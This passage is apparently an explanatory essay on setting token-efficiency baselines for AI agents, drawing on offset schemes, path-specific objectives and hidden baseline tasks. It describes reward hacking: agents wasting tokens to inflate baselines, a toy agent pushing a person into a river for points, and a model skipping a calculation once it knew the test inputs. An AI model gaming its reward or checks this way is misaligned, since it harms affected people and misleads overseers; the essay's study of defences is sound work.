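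| How the score was calculated | Kimi K3's rank |
|---|---|
| Share of the original running time saved | 11th |
| That saving as a proportion of the best agent's saving | 8th |
| Average speed relative to the best agent's (harmonic mean) | 12th |

Kimi K3 came last on the third measure mainly because its program failed on one task, where the best program ran 89 times as fast as the original. The Paris Agreement's option of setting baselines from the best-performing comparable activities is just as sensitive to a single result, since one outstanding performer can change the standard for everyone.

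An expert's program is not a permanent reference either. For that task, Liu and colleagues wrote a solver that ran 21 to 22 times as fast as the original, but one agent's program ran about 26 times as fast. Small errors in the baseline matter most when the reward is near zero. In a set of 842 runs, raising every baseline by 1 per cent would have given a small reward to 50 correct programs that had earned nothing.

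### Leaving the baseline out of the credit

A baseline based on the agent's own past spending adjusts to the work the agent does. A developer who wants to keep such a baseline can have training ignore the effect of the agent's actions on it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method of this kind. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, and its method rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through delicate parts.

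In an example from Farquhar and his co-authors, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and his co-authors instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to what has happened.

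Efficiency bonuses require care in setting the baseline. Suppose an agent would normally use 10,000 tokens on each of the five baseline tasks but uses 11,000 on one of them, raising the average baseline to 10,200. If training still calculates the later bonuses from 10,000, the extra 1,000 tokens earn nothing. If the agent spent them on notes that reduce token use on later tasks, it still gets credit for those savings. It would lose that credit if the developer treated each task as a separate episode.

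The developer has to decide what "normally" means. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that the developer trusts, using a rule for how the delicate part tends to change, or holding that part at its starting value. Each method gives an estimate of business as usual that can be as wrong as a forecast of deforestation, but the agent's behavior cannot cause the error.

The closest rule in offset schemes is to set the baseline using data from before anyone knew about the scheme. Once the scheme is public, a regulator cannot make a company ignore money it will receive later, whereas a developer can choose what counts in training.

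The method has two drawbacks. The agent with the ice cream earns 1 point instead of 10. Also, over more than one step, the developer cannot learn from experiments alone what would have happened without the agent's influence, and so needs a simulator or further assumptions. This second drawback is less of an obstacle for a token baseline, because the developer knows its formula.

Side effects also remain. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because the users grew fonder of whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. In the same way, an agent that is long-winded by habit would still receive a generous baseline. The method may also fail to restrain a deployed agent that has read the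 bonus rule.

### Hidden baseline tasks

The developer can also hide which tasks set the baseline, for example by secretly picking five of the agent's 25 tasks at random and paying the bonus on the other 20. If the agent wastes 1,000 tokens on a task, it has a one in five chance of raising the baseline and earning the bonus on 4,000 tokens, and a four in five chance of losing the bonus on 1,000. The expected gain and loss are both 800 tokens, so waste earns nothing on average.

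Saving earns nothing either, because an agent that halves its token use on every task also halves its baseline. The developer can restore the incentive to save by adding a penalty per token, or by training on each task separately, so that each token the agent uses on a bonus task lowers its reward but it gets no credit for raising the baseline.

Electricity customers already pay for every kilowatt-hour, so they would lose money by deliberately wasting power if the baseline days were hidden from them. The scheme in which customers report their own baselines relies on similar uncertainty. For the developer, the drawbacks are that a fifth of the tasks earn no bonus and that the baseline is noisy, since the five tasks chosen to set it may happen to be easy.

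Hidden inputs also help protect quality. Zhang and colleagues found that when models knew the test inputs, one of them could skip a calculation and still pass. Liu and colleagues check programs on private inputs and require complete outputs, and in some tasks the program must also recover from a saved file. To test these checks, they wrote eight faulty programs for two tasks. All eight failed, including four that had passed simpler tests of single components. But fresh inputs add some randomness. When Liu and colleagues scored 173 finished programs twice more, ten passed once and failed once.

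Secrecy works only while the agent cannot recognise the baseline tasks. In the example with 25 tasks, waste breaks even when the agent thinks a task has a 20 per cent chance of setting the baseline, so any clue that raises its estimate above 20 per cent makes waste increase its expected reward. A penalty on every token gives some protection. If the penalty equals the bonus, r, the agent has to be more than 40 per cent sure that a task sets the baseline before waste increases its expected reward. If the penalty is 4r, waste does not increase the expected reward even when the agent is certain.
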